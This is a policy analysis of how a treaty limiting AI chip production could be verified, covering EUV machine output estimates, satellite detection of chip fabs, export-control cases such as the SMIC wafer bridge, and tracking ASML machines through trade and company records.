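ASML rates its current standard EUV machine at up to 230 wafers an hour, and the previous model processed 160, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. Machines in use are much slower. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) divided ASML's exposure totals for 2019 to 2022, with gaps filled by interpolation, by the number of machines. The average was about 900 to 1,000 exposures a day, or around 40 an hour. Patel assumes 75 an hour with the machine available 90% of the time, or about 590,000 exposures a year. A 2018 ASML rule of thumb, quoted in Live in the Future's *Semiconductor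 Math*, supports his figure. It held that one machine was supposed to print a single layer for 45,000 wafer starts a month, or 540,000 exposures a year.

Newer chip generations need more EUV exposures per wafer. In 2022, ASML put the number of EUV layers at more than 10 for the 5-nanometer generation and about 20 for 3-nanometer, according to SemiWiki. Live in the Future cites an estimate of 25 layers for the first version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 80% more than for 5-nanometer. That implies about 14 layers for 5-nanometer, the H100's generation.

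A wafer holds roughly 60 H100-sized chips. Nvidia and TSMC do not publish how many of them work, so the calculation uses a range of 30 to 50. The upper half of that range is plausible because Nvidia can switch off a defective part of a chip and sell the rest.

**Power.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling.

| | Low | Middle | High |
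|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 38 | 75 | 230 |
| Working hours per year | 8,760 (the hourly average already includes stops) | 7,884 | 7,884 |
| EUV exposures per wafer | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Wafers per year | 24,000 | 42,000 | 181,000 |
| Good chips per wafer | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| H100s per year | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 9 million |
| Data center power | 1,000 MW | 2,400 MW | 12,700 MW |

The high case is about 13 times the low one. Most of the gap comes from the machine's speed and working hours, which together differ by a factor of 5.5. Good chips per wafer differ by a factor of 1.7, and exposures per wafer by 1.4. Improving the estimate should therefore start with finding out how many wafers the machines actually expose.

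The middle case is the most useful of the three for estimating a secret fab's output. No factory runs at the rated speed for 90% of the year, because fine patterns often need a longer exposure and the machine has to wait for wafers from other tools. Chen's average is too low for a secret fab because it covers early models, research wafers and a lot of idle time. In the scenarios he tried, machines running at 120 wafers an hour would have to stand idle more than 60% of the time to produce so little, and a state that had gone to the trouble of hiding a machine would keep it busy.

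### The SemiAnalysis estimate

In the best-known published estimate of this kind, Patel calculates that each gigawatt of AI data centers built in a year requires about 3.5 EUV machines. He bases this on Nvidia's Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. He says a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer chips and 170,000 wafers of memory.

The 3-nanometer wafers need 20 EUV exposures each, which comes to 1.1 million. Patel estimates about 2 million exposures for all the wafers but doesn't show the rest of the calculation. ASML's layer counts give about the same total, since 14 exposures for each 5-nanometer wafer and five for each memory wafer add about 930,000. One machine makes 590,000 exposures a year, so making 2 million in a year takes 3.4 machines.

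Memory thus accounts for more than 40% of the EUV exposures needed to make the chips in an AI data center, which is another reason to include memory fabs in any count.

At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, one machine supports about 290 megawatts a year, an eighth of the 2,400 in the middle case above. Part of the gap arises because Patel includes memory, which nearly doubles the number of exposures, and because his 3-nanometer wafers need 20 exposures where the H100's need 14. The remaining factor of three is a difference in how much data center power each wafer supports. Patel's numbers work out to 18 kilowatts per 3-nanometer wafer, while a wafer of H100s with 40 good chips supports 56.

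Part of the remaining difference probably comes from other chips in the Rubin racks, such as central processors, that use the same wafers. A new chip also tends to have more defects in its first year. These may not explain all of the difference, and Patel's wafer count looks high. His figure is the safer one for estimating how much computing a limit would allow, since it covers memory and supporting chips that a real data center needs. It may be too low, perhaps by a factor of two or three, for estimating what a cheater could achieve.

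By Patel's figure, the 314 machines now in use could support about 90 gigawatts of new AI data centers a year if they printed nothing else. He expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centers in 2026, which would take 70 machines, or a little over a fifth of the total. Most of the rest print chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers. Capping the number of machines at today's level would therefore still allow AI to grow a lot by taking capacity from other uses.

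### How many hidden machines would matter

A threshold for EUV machines has to be set by comparison with what each side already has, because more computing is more useful and there is no natural cutoff. For plutonium, by contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses a fixed threshold of 8 kilograms. It calls this a "significant quantity", the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone has made a bomb.

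In October 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, published rough estimates that China had computing power equal to around 1 million H100s and America had more than 30 million. China's figure covers Chinese-designed chips inside the country. Chinese companies can rent almost the same amount of computing power in data centers abroad.

At Patel's rate, one machine adds 290 megawatts a year, enough to run about 200,000 H100s. In the middle case of the table below, it adds 1.7 million H100s, if the memory comes from elsewhere. The table uses these two rates as the ends of its range.

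| Goal of the violation | Hidden machines needed |
|---|---|
| Make 50,000 processors, Knaan Harpaz's minimum for frontier training | One, for between two weeks and three months |
| Double China's stock in a year | One to five |
| Add a tenth to America's stock in a year | Two to fifteen |
| Build a 5-gigawatt fleet in two years | Two to nine |

Patel expected Anthropic, the American AI developer, to have about five gigawatts by the end of 2026. A state would therefore need several machines to secretly supply a commercially competitive AI company with chips, but one machine is enough for a military program that only needs to train one dangerous model. The times in the first row exclude the months a wafer spends in the fab.

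The number of chips produced also depends on how long a machine stays hidden. One machine running for five years makes as many chips as five machines running for one year, and those chips keep working afterwards. A treaty could therefore set its threshold in machine-years. Five machine-years is a reasonable definition of a significant violation because, at Patel's rate, that would produce about a million H100s, as much computing as China is thought to have now. Inspectors would then need to find five machines within a year, or a single machine within five years.

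Five machines are less than 2% of the 314 in use. A count that was wrong by 2% could miss a violation of this size, so verification would have to account for each machine by serial number. The 26 decommissioned machines would matter as much as the ones in use. Old machines are slower, and some may have been used for spare parts, but at Chen's average speed all 26 could still support about 4 gigawatts of new AI data centers a year.

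Hidden machines matter this much only if the legal fleet's output stays constant. Upgrading every installed machine to run 2% faster would add as much output as six new machines, and ASML sells upgrades that increase speed by far more than that.

A hidden EUV machine also couldn't make chips by itself. Patel counts about 70 layers of lithography on a 3-nanometer wafer, of which EUV prints only 20, so a secret fab would need DUV machines for the other 50 and a full set of tools for etching, deposition and inspection. In the middle case, one EUV machine supports about 3,500 wafer starts a month, while a commercial fab typically runs tens of thousands. The secret fab could therefore fit in a much smaller building than the ones in Tainan or Phoenix.

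The commercial reward for cheating would be large. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI data center costs roughly $50 billion and that the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make its chips cost $1.2 billion. Each machine, which costs about $340 million, thus supports about $14 billion of data centers a year. If a treaty made chips scarce, an extra machine would be worth even more.

### Whether the concentration will last

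Chipmaking is spreading to more countries, but mostly under the same companies. TSMC and Samsung are building fabs in the United States. Intel is expanding there too, and Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* lists its expansion among the projects that need more EUV machines. By 2030 the number of sites with leading-edge processor fabs could rise from eight to about twelve. Rapidus would be the only new company operating one, unless Musk's Terafab is also built.

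Taiwan and South Korea, the established centers of chipmaking, still account for most of ASML's equipment sales. According to Tom's Hardware, Taiwan's share was 32% in the third quarter of 2026 and South Korea's was 31%, compared with 13% for the United States and 1% for the rest of Asia outside China, which includes Japan. Sales in one quarter can be unusual, and these figures include older kinds of machine, but they do not show American or Japanese fabs catching up.

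Europe has even less under way. Intel cancelled its planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, in 2025, and the one that TSMC and its partners are building in Dresden will make older kinds of chip. Ireland remains the only European country that makes processors with EUV in volume.

This spread adds a few sites to watch and a few governments that would have to agree to a limit. Nearly all the new sites are in the United States and allied countries. More fabs in Arizona or Hokkaido would make a limit on fab buildings somewhat harder to negotiate, but a limit on machines would still involve only one supplier, because every new site depends on machines from ASML.

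China bought 23% of ASML's equipment by value in the third quarter, all of it older than EUV. The Economist reported that Chinese engineers are working on their own EUV machine, but most industry experts think a fully functional one could be a decade away. If they are right, EUV will stay concentrated beyond 2030, the date of the rest of the industry's targets. AI chipmaking is less certain to stay concentrated, because China imported about 90 DUV immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and its chipmakers already use such machines to make AI chips. The count of 314 does not include those machines.

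## What satellites can show about a chip fab

The counts of fabs so far rest mostly on company announcements. A state that broke a limit would announce nothing, so other states would have to notice that a large new plant exists, establish that it is a leading-edge fab, and estimate how many AI chips it makes. Satellites are very good for spotting plants, but they help much less in identifying leading-edge fabs and reveal little about output.

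*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists remote sensing as a way to detect both data centers and chip manufacturing from their appearance and heat, but explains how this would work only for data centers. The paper relies on inspectors inside the fab to determine how many chips it produces. Fabs also have their own features that can be observed from outside, some more informative than others.

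### A fab from above

The best commercial satellites can distinguish objects about 30 centimeters across, so their images can show cars and rooftop fans. Others photograph most of the world's land nearly every day at about three meters per pixel, which is enough to track construction. Radar satellites work through cloud, and infrared sensors detect waste heat.

Size is a fab's most obvious feature. TSMC says each of its leading-edge buildings in Tainan has a cleanroom of 58,000 square meters, about the area of eight soccer fields. But other industries have buildings that are as large or larger. Tesla's battery plant in Nevada, for example, covers about 176,000 square meters of ground.

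The cleanroom takes up the middle of the building. Fans and filters above it push air down through a perforated floor, and pumps and pipes fill the levels below. From outside, the building is therefore a tall block with few windows and a roof crowded with air handlers and exhaust stacks.

Most large fabs have their own substation. TSMC expected its first Phoenix fab to use about 2.85 gigawatt-hours of electricity a day, an average of about 120 megawatts. Analysts can measure the transformers in an image to estimate the most power a site could draw, but the transformers look the same whether the fab is busy or idle.

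Water treatment takes up space too, because fabs rinse wafers with ultrapure water after many steps. TSMC estimated that the same Phoenix fab would need about 4.7 million gallons (18,000 cubic meters) a day, but expected recycling to cut the amount drawn from the city to about 1 million gallons. The city's meter readings would then leave out nearly four-fifths of the fab's water use.

Gas plants can help identify a fab in satellite images. Fabs use so much nitrogen that suppliers often make it on site, by cooling air and separating it in tall insulated towers. The gas company Linde committed about $600 million to such a plant in Phoenix. EUV machines also need a steady flow of hydrogen to keep their mirrors clean, so an unusually large hydrogen supply is one of the few outward hints of EUV, though fabs without EUV use some hydrogen too.

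Almost all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, and the cleanroom has to stay within a fraction of a degree of its set temperature, so rows of chillers and cooling towers run day and night. A thermal image can show that a fab is switched on, but not that it is processing wafers.

Satellite images show more about a fab during construction than after it is finished. Crews dig deep foundations and then pour a waffle slab, a thick concrete floor with regularly spaced holes that damps vibration and lets air through. Next they put up long steel trusses, because the cleanroom can have only a few columns. The utility buildings and gas plant go up alongside, and the tools arrive last. Construction takes long enough that satellites have plenty of time to photograph it, but the slab is visible only until the roof covers it.

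Hardly any of this is unique to leading-edge fabs. The table compares them with memory fabs, "mature-node" fabs (which use older processes), and display and battery plants.

| Feature of a leading-edge fab | Memory fab | Mature-node fab | Display plant | Battery plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production floor of several hectares | Yes | At the largest sites | Yes | Yes |
| Cleanroom on a waffle slab | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it has dry rooms |
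| Substation for 100 megawatts or more | Yes | At the largest sites | Yes | At the largest sites |
| Ultrapure water plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small, if any |
| Nitrogen plant on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom |
| Heavy cooling day and night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large hydrogen supply | If it uses EUV | Usually smaller | Usually smaller | No |

An experienced analyst can probably use a site's water and gas equipment to rule out a battery plant. Display plants handle glass sheets up to about 3 by 3.5 meters, so their halls and loading areas tend to be bigger than a chip fab's.

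Processor fabs are hardest to tell apart from other chip fabs. Micron plans memory fabs near Syracuse, New York, with 600,000 square feet (about 56,000 square meters) of cleanroom each, which is within 4% of the figure for a Tainan building. Its environmental filings forecast that four of them will use about 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or around 450 megawatts each, so high power use does not distinguish processor fabs either. Texas Instruments makes analog chips with 45- to 130-nanometer processes at two connected fabs in Richardson, Texas. Together they have about 630,000 square feet of cleanroom, which is also almost exactly as much as one Tainan building.

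This matters because mature-node fabs are common. If a country is building twenty large fabs and two are leading-edge, an observer who recognises all twenty as fabs and suspects each of being leading-edge will be wrong about eighteen of them.

### How small a fab could satellites miss?

A commercial-size fab is very hard to build unnoticed. Construction occupies hectares of open ground for well over a year and requires roads, power lines and thousands of workers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite detection of fab construction as highly feasible, and this is right for plants like those in Tainan or Phoenix.

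But a violation need not be that big. TSMC expected its first three Tainan buildings to produce more than a million wafers a year together, or about 28,000 a month each, which is roughly two square meters of cleanroom for each monthly wafer start. At that ratio, one EUV machine, which supports about 3,500 wafer starts a month in the middle case above, would need about 7,300 square meters, about the size of a soccer field. Scaling down the power use of TSMC's first Phoenix fab in the same way gives about 20 megawatts, if that fab starts 20,000 wafers a month as the company originally planned.

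| | One EUV machine | Five EUV machines | One Tainan building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 3,500 | 17,500 | 28,000 |
| Cleanroom, square meters | 7,300 | 37,000 | 58,000 |
| Average power at Phoenix's rate | 20 MW | 105 MW | 170 MW |

The real figures for a small fab would be higher, because it needs at least one of every tool, even if it uses some of them very little. Even at twice the size, a fab with one EUV machine would be no bigger than many warehouses. It would be visible in satellite images, but only as one building among thousands.

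Finding an undeclared fab takes more work than watching a known one. If a treaty lists existing fabs, analysts can concentrate on a few dozen sites and spot an extension within weeks. To find undeclared fabs, they have to search the whole country and check every large industrial building put up since the treaty began. Software can flag new construction, but people still have to decide which flagged sites deserve attention.

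Satellites may also miss a fab that is deliberately concealed. Wasil and colleagues mention underground construction and hidden cooling as ways to conceal data centers from satellites. There is more to hide at a fab, which also needs water and gas plants and a regular supply of chemicals.

How reliably satellites can detect a fab therefore depends on its size. Parties could be nearly certain of detecting a new plant on the scale of Tainan during construction. They would still have a good chance of detecting a fab with five machines, because few ordinary factories draw 100 megawatts. They could not rely on imagery alone to detect a fab with one machine. Such a fab could still matter, because it could reach the threshold of five machine-years suggested above.

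### The plants in Guanlan

Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, is a good test case for what satellite images can establish. In May 2025 the Financial Times published an investigation linking three new plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen, to the company. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper compared Planet Labs satellite images from 2022 and April 2025, and also drew on people close to the manufacturers and on visits to the site.

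The images showed that a huge complex had gone up on the site within three years. Everything else of interest came from people, who said that Huawei runs one of the plants and makes 7-nanometer processors for phones and AI there. They also said that the other plants are run by SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools, and SwaySure, which makes DRAM (the working memory of computers).

Two press summaries of the same investigation conflict on whether Huawei's plant had started operating. heise online reported that it had, whereas Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* described all three plants as under construction. New satellite images would not necessarily settle the question, because a fab can look finished from above long before its tools are running.

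The dispute over who runs the plant is more serious. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* that industry sources think the plant attributed to Huawei probably belongs to SwaySure. They also cite an analysis of satellite images by the South Korean outlet The Elec, which suggests that SwaySure runs three fabs. If the sources are right, the plant makes memory, not AI processors. Whether a treaty limited to processor fabs covered the plant would then depend on who runs it, and two news organizations did not resolve that question using satellite images.

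Company records also do not establish whether SiCarrier is linked to Huawei. The Chinese registry lists SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment company that belongs to the city of Shenzhen, according to Sinocities' *China's Chip Cities*. The evidence for a link to Huawei is a US Commerce Department list that gives "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's other names. Huawei has rejected reports that it operates a network of state-backed fabs.

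Rumors that Huawei was involved in five chip plants had been circulating since 2023, apparently before imagery drew attention to them. TRT World's *China's Huawei building 'secret network for chips', trade group claims* reports a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, that Huawei was building three plants and had acquired at least two existing ones. Satellites could in principle have found the three new plants, but they would have shown nothing unusual at the two acquired ones, because a plant looks the same after it changes hands.

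Huawei's fabs have been hard to count. Tsai and Li give a total of 11, based on South Korean reports. But they assign nine to three companies, and adding the three that The Elec attributes to SwaySure makes 12. Tsai and Li also describe ten research sites, some so large that analysts suspect they produce chips on a limited scale. One cluster in Dongguan reportedly has six large buildings. Including the research sites could bring the total to about 20. Nobody disputes that the buildings exist, but whether a research building counts as a fab depends on what people do inside.

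Capacity claims are equally hard to confirm from satellite images, though the images can expose some impossible ones. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* reports that Huawei, SwaySure and the Shenzhen government are building a DRAM fab with a planned capacity of 140,000 wafer starts a month. The figure comes from industry sources and has not been independently confirmed. At Tainan's ratio of cleanroom area to wafer starts, the fab would need about 290,000 square meters of cleanroom, or five Tainan buildings. DRAM takes fewer processing steps than a leading-edge processor, so the fab may need much less. But if the only candidate site had room for just a tenth of that area, analysts could safely dismiss the claim.

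Satellite images justify high confidence that Guanlan has several large plants, and the involvement of chip companies makes it likely that at least some are fabs. The images show very little about which one makes AI processors. The best evidence on that still comes from people close to the companies, who disagree with each other.

### The SMIC wafer bridge

*Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that a "wafer bridge" connects two buildings belonging to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The bridge is an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings, so the two cleanrooms can work as a single fab.

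When the article appeared in October 2024, however, American export controls treated the buildings separately. One made advanced chips and was on the Entity List, the US government's list of companies and sites that suppliers need a license to serve. The other officially ran only older processes and could import most kinds of chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could use those tools to make its advanced chips.

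Satellite images can show a bridge between two buildings but not the track inside it or the processes at each end, so the rest of the account depends on other information. Patel and colleagues infer from the bridge and the obvious incentive that SMIC shares tools, but they offer no direct evidence that restricted wafers crossed the bridge. The inference is reasonable, but a bridge alone is weak evidence, because Texas Instruments connects its two Richardson fabs in the same way, with about 15 miles of overhead track, and both make mature-node chips.

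Five weeks after the article, the US government closed this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight "red flags", warning signs that exporters must resolve before a sale. One concerns buildings physically connected to a site that makes advanced chips, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) noted. The current wording, in the bureau's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, covers any "bridge, tunnel, or other connection". The connected buildings now count as one facility under the controls on chipmaking equipment, unless the bureau issues an opinion that the facility in question does not make advanced chips.

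A visible connection is enough to bring the second building under the controls, even if the agency does not know what crosses the bridge. The exporter or the fab's owner then has to show that the building is harmless. A treaty could use the same approach by treating any building connected to a leading-edge fab as leading-edge until its owner lets inspectors in, although the connection alone would not prove a violation.

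If connected buildings count as one fab, though, a chipmaker could get around a ban on new fabs by putting up another building, adding a bridge and calling it an extension. A treaty would do better to limit the total cleanroom area of each site and use physical connections only to decide which buildings the limit covers.

The American red flag for joined buildings can miss suspicious plants nearby. Patel and colleagues used satellite images to point out that a company called Pengjin was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced chips. Pengjin officially works on gallium nitride, a material for other kinds of chip, and could import nearly all advanced Western tools. The images show that the plants are close together, but the claim that Huawei controls both comes from research into the companies. The red flag would not apply without a physical connection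 between the plants, although workers could move tools or wafers across the street by truck. Patel and colleagues also warn that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later. They conclude that American officials should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable.

### What stays out of sight

Checking a limit on leading-edge fabs depends most on knowing their process node, which has no reliable outward sign. Even people who follow the industry closely have trouble identifying it. In its 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that public commenters on earlier rules had asked the government to name the facilities that make advanced chips. To spot red flags, the bureau tells exporters to look at a customer's old marketing material, orders for equipment too advanced for the customer's stated technology, and managers who came from blacklisted companies.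 None of these appears in a satellite image. A conversion like the one at TSMC's Fab 15 is even harder to detect, because the exterior may hardly change.

It would help a great deal to know which machines a fab contains, but satellites show only crates and trucks. An EUV machine draws a little over a megawatt, about 1% of the average load that TSMC expected at its first Phoenix fab, so adding one would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in power use. For many other tools, even seeing them unpacked would not show whether the fab can make advanced chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved several kinds, including some for etching, annealing and cleaning, to a less restrictive export-control category because of their "node-agnostic nature" and established use in older fabs.

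An outside observer cannot measure yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because a wafer on which every chip fails takes as much power, water and gas to make as a perfect one. Given the range in the H100 estimate above, two identical fabs could differ by two-thirds in the number of processors they deliver.

A fab's products are too small to track from above. A standard carrying box holds 25 wafers. At 40 good chips per wafer, the 50,000 processors that Knaan Harpaz regards as the minimum for frontier training come from 1,250 wafers, which fill 50 boxes. One delivery van could take them all to a packaging plant, and it would look the same as a van full of phone chips. Counting the trucks that leave a fab is therefore almost useless for estimating how much computing power it has produced.

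Analysts can still roughly estimate output from the size of the cleanroom, but the errors multiply. If the floor space needed per wafer is uncertain by a factor of two, the fab could be running at anywhere from 60% to 100% of capacity, and the yield is as uncertain as in the H100 estimate, the highest result would be almost six times the lowest. That range doesn't yet account for the share of wafers that hold AI chips. If that share could be anything from zero to all, the lower end falls to zero, and the estimate gives only an upper limit on what the building could produce.

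Data centers are easier to measure by satellite than fabs because their power use is closely tied to their computing capacity. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate one campus at up to 286 megawatts. A fab's power use is much less closely tied to the number of AI chips it makes.

Satellite images are therefore good for checking a ban on new commercial-size fabs but poor for checking a quota on wafers. If a rule applies only to leading-edge fabs, images can justify suspicion but rarely prove a violation. Nuclear inspectors use satellites with this limitation in mind. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares images with what states have told it about their nuclear activities and uses the images to plan inspections, as Wasil and colleagues describe. A fab treaty without inspectors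 would need another way to find out what a suspicious building contains. The most promising is to trace the machines, since a manufacturer had to build, sell and deliver them.

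## Tracking lithography machines through trade records and their manufacturer

A lithography machine generates records as it moves from the factory to the fab. ASML makes every EUV machine, and nearly all of them go to TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix or Micron. With one seller and so few buyers, a government could in principle keep a list of every EUV machine in the world, though the quality of the list would depend on which records the government could see.

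| Evidence | What it covers | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports | Machines sold each quarter, and sales by region | Anyone |
| Customs statistics | Value and weight of goods that cross a border | Anyone, where governments publish them |
| Export licenses | Seller, buyer, item and stated use | The government that issues the license |
| Shipping and installation records | Serial number, route and place in the fab | ASML, its carriers and the customer |
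| Remote connection | Whether a machine is running and online | ASML and the customer |
| Servicing and spare parts | Engineers' visits, parts fitted and removed | ASML and the customer |

### What any government can read

ASML is a listed company, so every quarter it publishes how many EUV machines it has sold and how its sales divide among regions. One machine can visibly change these figures. A standard EUV machine sells for about $270 million, roughly 2% of ASML's revenue in its record third quarter of 2026. Europe accounted for 0% of its sales of new systems in each of the two quarters before that, according to Alliancy's *Champions européens*, so an analyst can be fairly sure that ASML booked no EUV sale to Intel's Irish fab in that time. One extra machine would be hard to notice in the figures for Taiwan, which buys them by the dozen.

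Sales by value are also a poor guide to the number of machines sold. China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales by value in 2024 but 59% of the lithography machines it sold, because Chinese fabs can buy only the cheaper kinds. The 59% figure comes from the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel that investigates competition with China, using data from ASML. China's share of system sales then fell from 36% to 19% in early 2026, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*, which attributes the drop to stricter controls. Fast-growing sales elsewhere would also have lowered the share, even if China had bought as many machines as before.

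Customs statistics provide a second count, independent of ASML's accounts. For example, an analyst can compare the exports to South Korea that the Netherlands reports with the matching imports that South Korea reports, and any gap would need explaining. But the six-digit customs code that most countries share covers all chipmaking machines, including those that etch or clean. Some countries use finer codes. Where they don't, analysts have to infer which exports are EUV machines from their price and weight (about 180 tonnes each), which is harder when a machine travels in several shipments. European Union rules also let a company ask statisticians to withhold figures that would expose its business.

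Neither source reliably shows where a machine goes after its first delivery. If a fab in Taiwan shipped an old EUV machine to China and declared it as used factory equipment, ASML's sales would not change and the customs entry would look ordinary. A move within one country would leave no customs record.

Public records can therefore be used to check a ban on all shipments, since any EUV sale in ASML's accounts after the start date would violate it. They can also give a rough total to compare with a worldwide ceiling. They are too coarse to check a ceiling for each country, because they could easily miss five machines, and hiding five would be a significant violation by the threshold suggested earlier.

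Governments can add their own intelligence, such as intercepted messages or satellite images of ASML's plant in Veldhoven. Such intelligence is national technical means in the strict sense. Published accounts and statistics are similar in that a rival can read them without asking, but it has to trust whoever compiled them. The other records in the table require the cooperation of ASML, its customers or the Netherlands, so a treaty that relies on them does not use national technical means.

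### What ASML and the Netherlands know

The Dutch government controls exports of EUV machines through licenses. Unlike customs statistics, a license links a machine to a named buyer, but it only permits shipment and doesn't prove that the machine arrived or stayed. License data can also be vague. The House committee obtained figures on one equipment maker's 196 applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The US government had approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The data did not identify the equipment, so the committee could only guess that most of it was for older processes.

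ASML's records are far more exact. Its engineers install each machine, and HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* reports that assembly takes months. ASML says customers cannot remove or relocate a machine without its help because moving one requires special handling. It also says it can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" in its EUV machines.

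That kind of alarm would be valuable to a treaty, but ASML can learn from a lost connection only that something has happened to a machine, not where the machine is going. A fault or planned maintenance may also look the same at first. The 26 decommissioned machines are a bigger gap because they have no power and send no signal, so ASML must rely on paperwork or visits to know where they are.

Servicing also helps ASML keep track of its machines. EUV machines need constant upkeep by ASML staff, so a stolen one would have to run without it. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would degrade after 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing the older machines in Chinese fabs. EUV machines are more delicate and would probably last less time. Even so, five hidden machines would reach the threshold of five machine-years if they ran well for just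 one year. Lack of service would limit a thief with one machine more, because that machine would have to run for five years.

### The dispute over a machine in China

At a meeting in April 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. Since 2019 the United States has kept the Netherlands from allowing exports of these machines to China. Both sides publicly described the meeting in friendly terms, and neither mentioned the machine. Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* made the allegation public in June.

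Lutnick had raised a concern about a whole machine. Other senior officials, who spoke anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines and components that could be used in them. They also accused ASML of giving technical support to SwaySure, the memory maker in Guanlan. They refused to show Bloomberg any proof, citing the sensitivity of their sources, and would not say whether they had seen evidence of a complete EUV machine in China.

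ASML responded with a document titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China", which it circulated in Washington. The 340 total comes from this document, which places none of them in China. ASML told American officials it knew the exact location of every machine. According to The Economist, the company also said that only it could transport the machines and that its engineers handled the components it shipped to customers' fabs. By July, ASML had repeatedly asked for evidence of Lutnick's allegation and received none.

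IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026) reports that the company pointed to the size of its machines, which are as big as a school bus and weigh 180 tons. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a new EUV machine travels in about 40 containers, and a government that wanted one badly enough could move them. It is much harder to explain where the machine would have come from. One of a handful of chipmakers would have had to give it up, risking its supply of new machines, and someone would then have had to rebuild it without ASML.

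ASML and the American officials may not contradict each other about components. ASML denies having shipped any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". The officials spoke of components that *could* be used in one, which might include parts that also fit older machines. Their claim about transport equipment is harder to reconcile with ASML's position. Read literally, ASML's denial does not cover equipment for moving a machine, since that is not used "in" the machine, but the company presented its statement as a denial of the whole allegation.

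Outside opinion mostly favors ASML on whether anyone shipped a complete machine to China. Many industry experts told The Economist that this was highly unlikely, though some thought related components could have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". On the public evidence, a complete ASML machine in China is very unlikely and a leak of parts is plausible. Secret evidence could change that assessment, but only the American government can weigh it.

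The Dutch government sided with ASML but did not endorse every detail. Its foreign ministry told Bloomberg that it enforced the rules on EUV exports "very strictly". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, repeated this in Washington in late June. On July 2 he said his government was not investigating the allegation, but would if there were something to investigate.

The American government had not acted publicly on its suspicion either. Centrum.cz's *USA obvinily nejcennější firmu Evropy, že propašovala zakázaný stroj do Číny* found no formal penalty against ASML in the public material from June, although American regulators fined Applied Materials in 2026 for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to China. The officials declined to comment when asked why they had not punished ASML if they had evidence. They may lack proof or be unwilling to expose a source.

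By early December, no public evidence had appeared of an EUV machine in China. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, repeated in an interview that the company knew where every EUV machine was and whether it was running, according to 凤凰网's *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (2026). By then the argument had moved to the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress that would give allies 150 days to adopt American rules on older lithography machines and their servicing. The Netherlands formally rejected the bill in November. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely unwise, but Congress could still pass it in December as part of the annual defense bill, according to HotNews.ro.

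### Buyers who hide behind other buyers

A record of who bought a machine helps only if the named buyer uses it. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP published an eleven-month study of sales to China by five companies that together sell 80% to 85% of the world's chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States.

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with these companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' combined revenue. State-owned firms accounted for 69% of the Chinese spending. Each of the five companies had the same five restricted Chinese firms, including SMIC and SwaySure, among its 30 largest customers in China. "Restricted" here means on one of three American lists, but some of the firms were added to a list only in December 2024, after most of the purchases.

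The committee thinks Chinese companies keep buying through "entity obfuscation", in which an unlisted firm takes over the role of one the United States has restricted. Its main example is Lam, whose sales to already restricted firms fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all firms listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Sales to the new buyers more than made up for the drop. Shared ownership gives some support to the committee's suspicion, because the Shenzhen city company that owns SiCarrier also owns SwaySure and two other restricted chipmakers.

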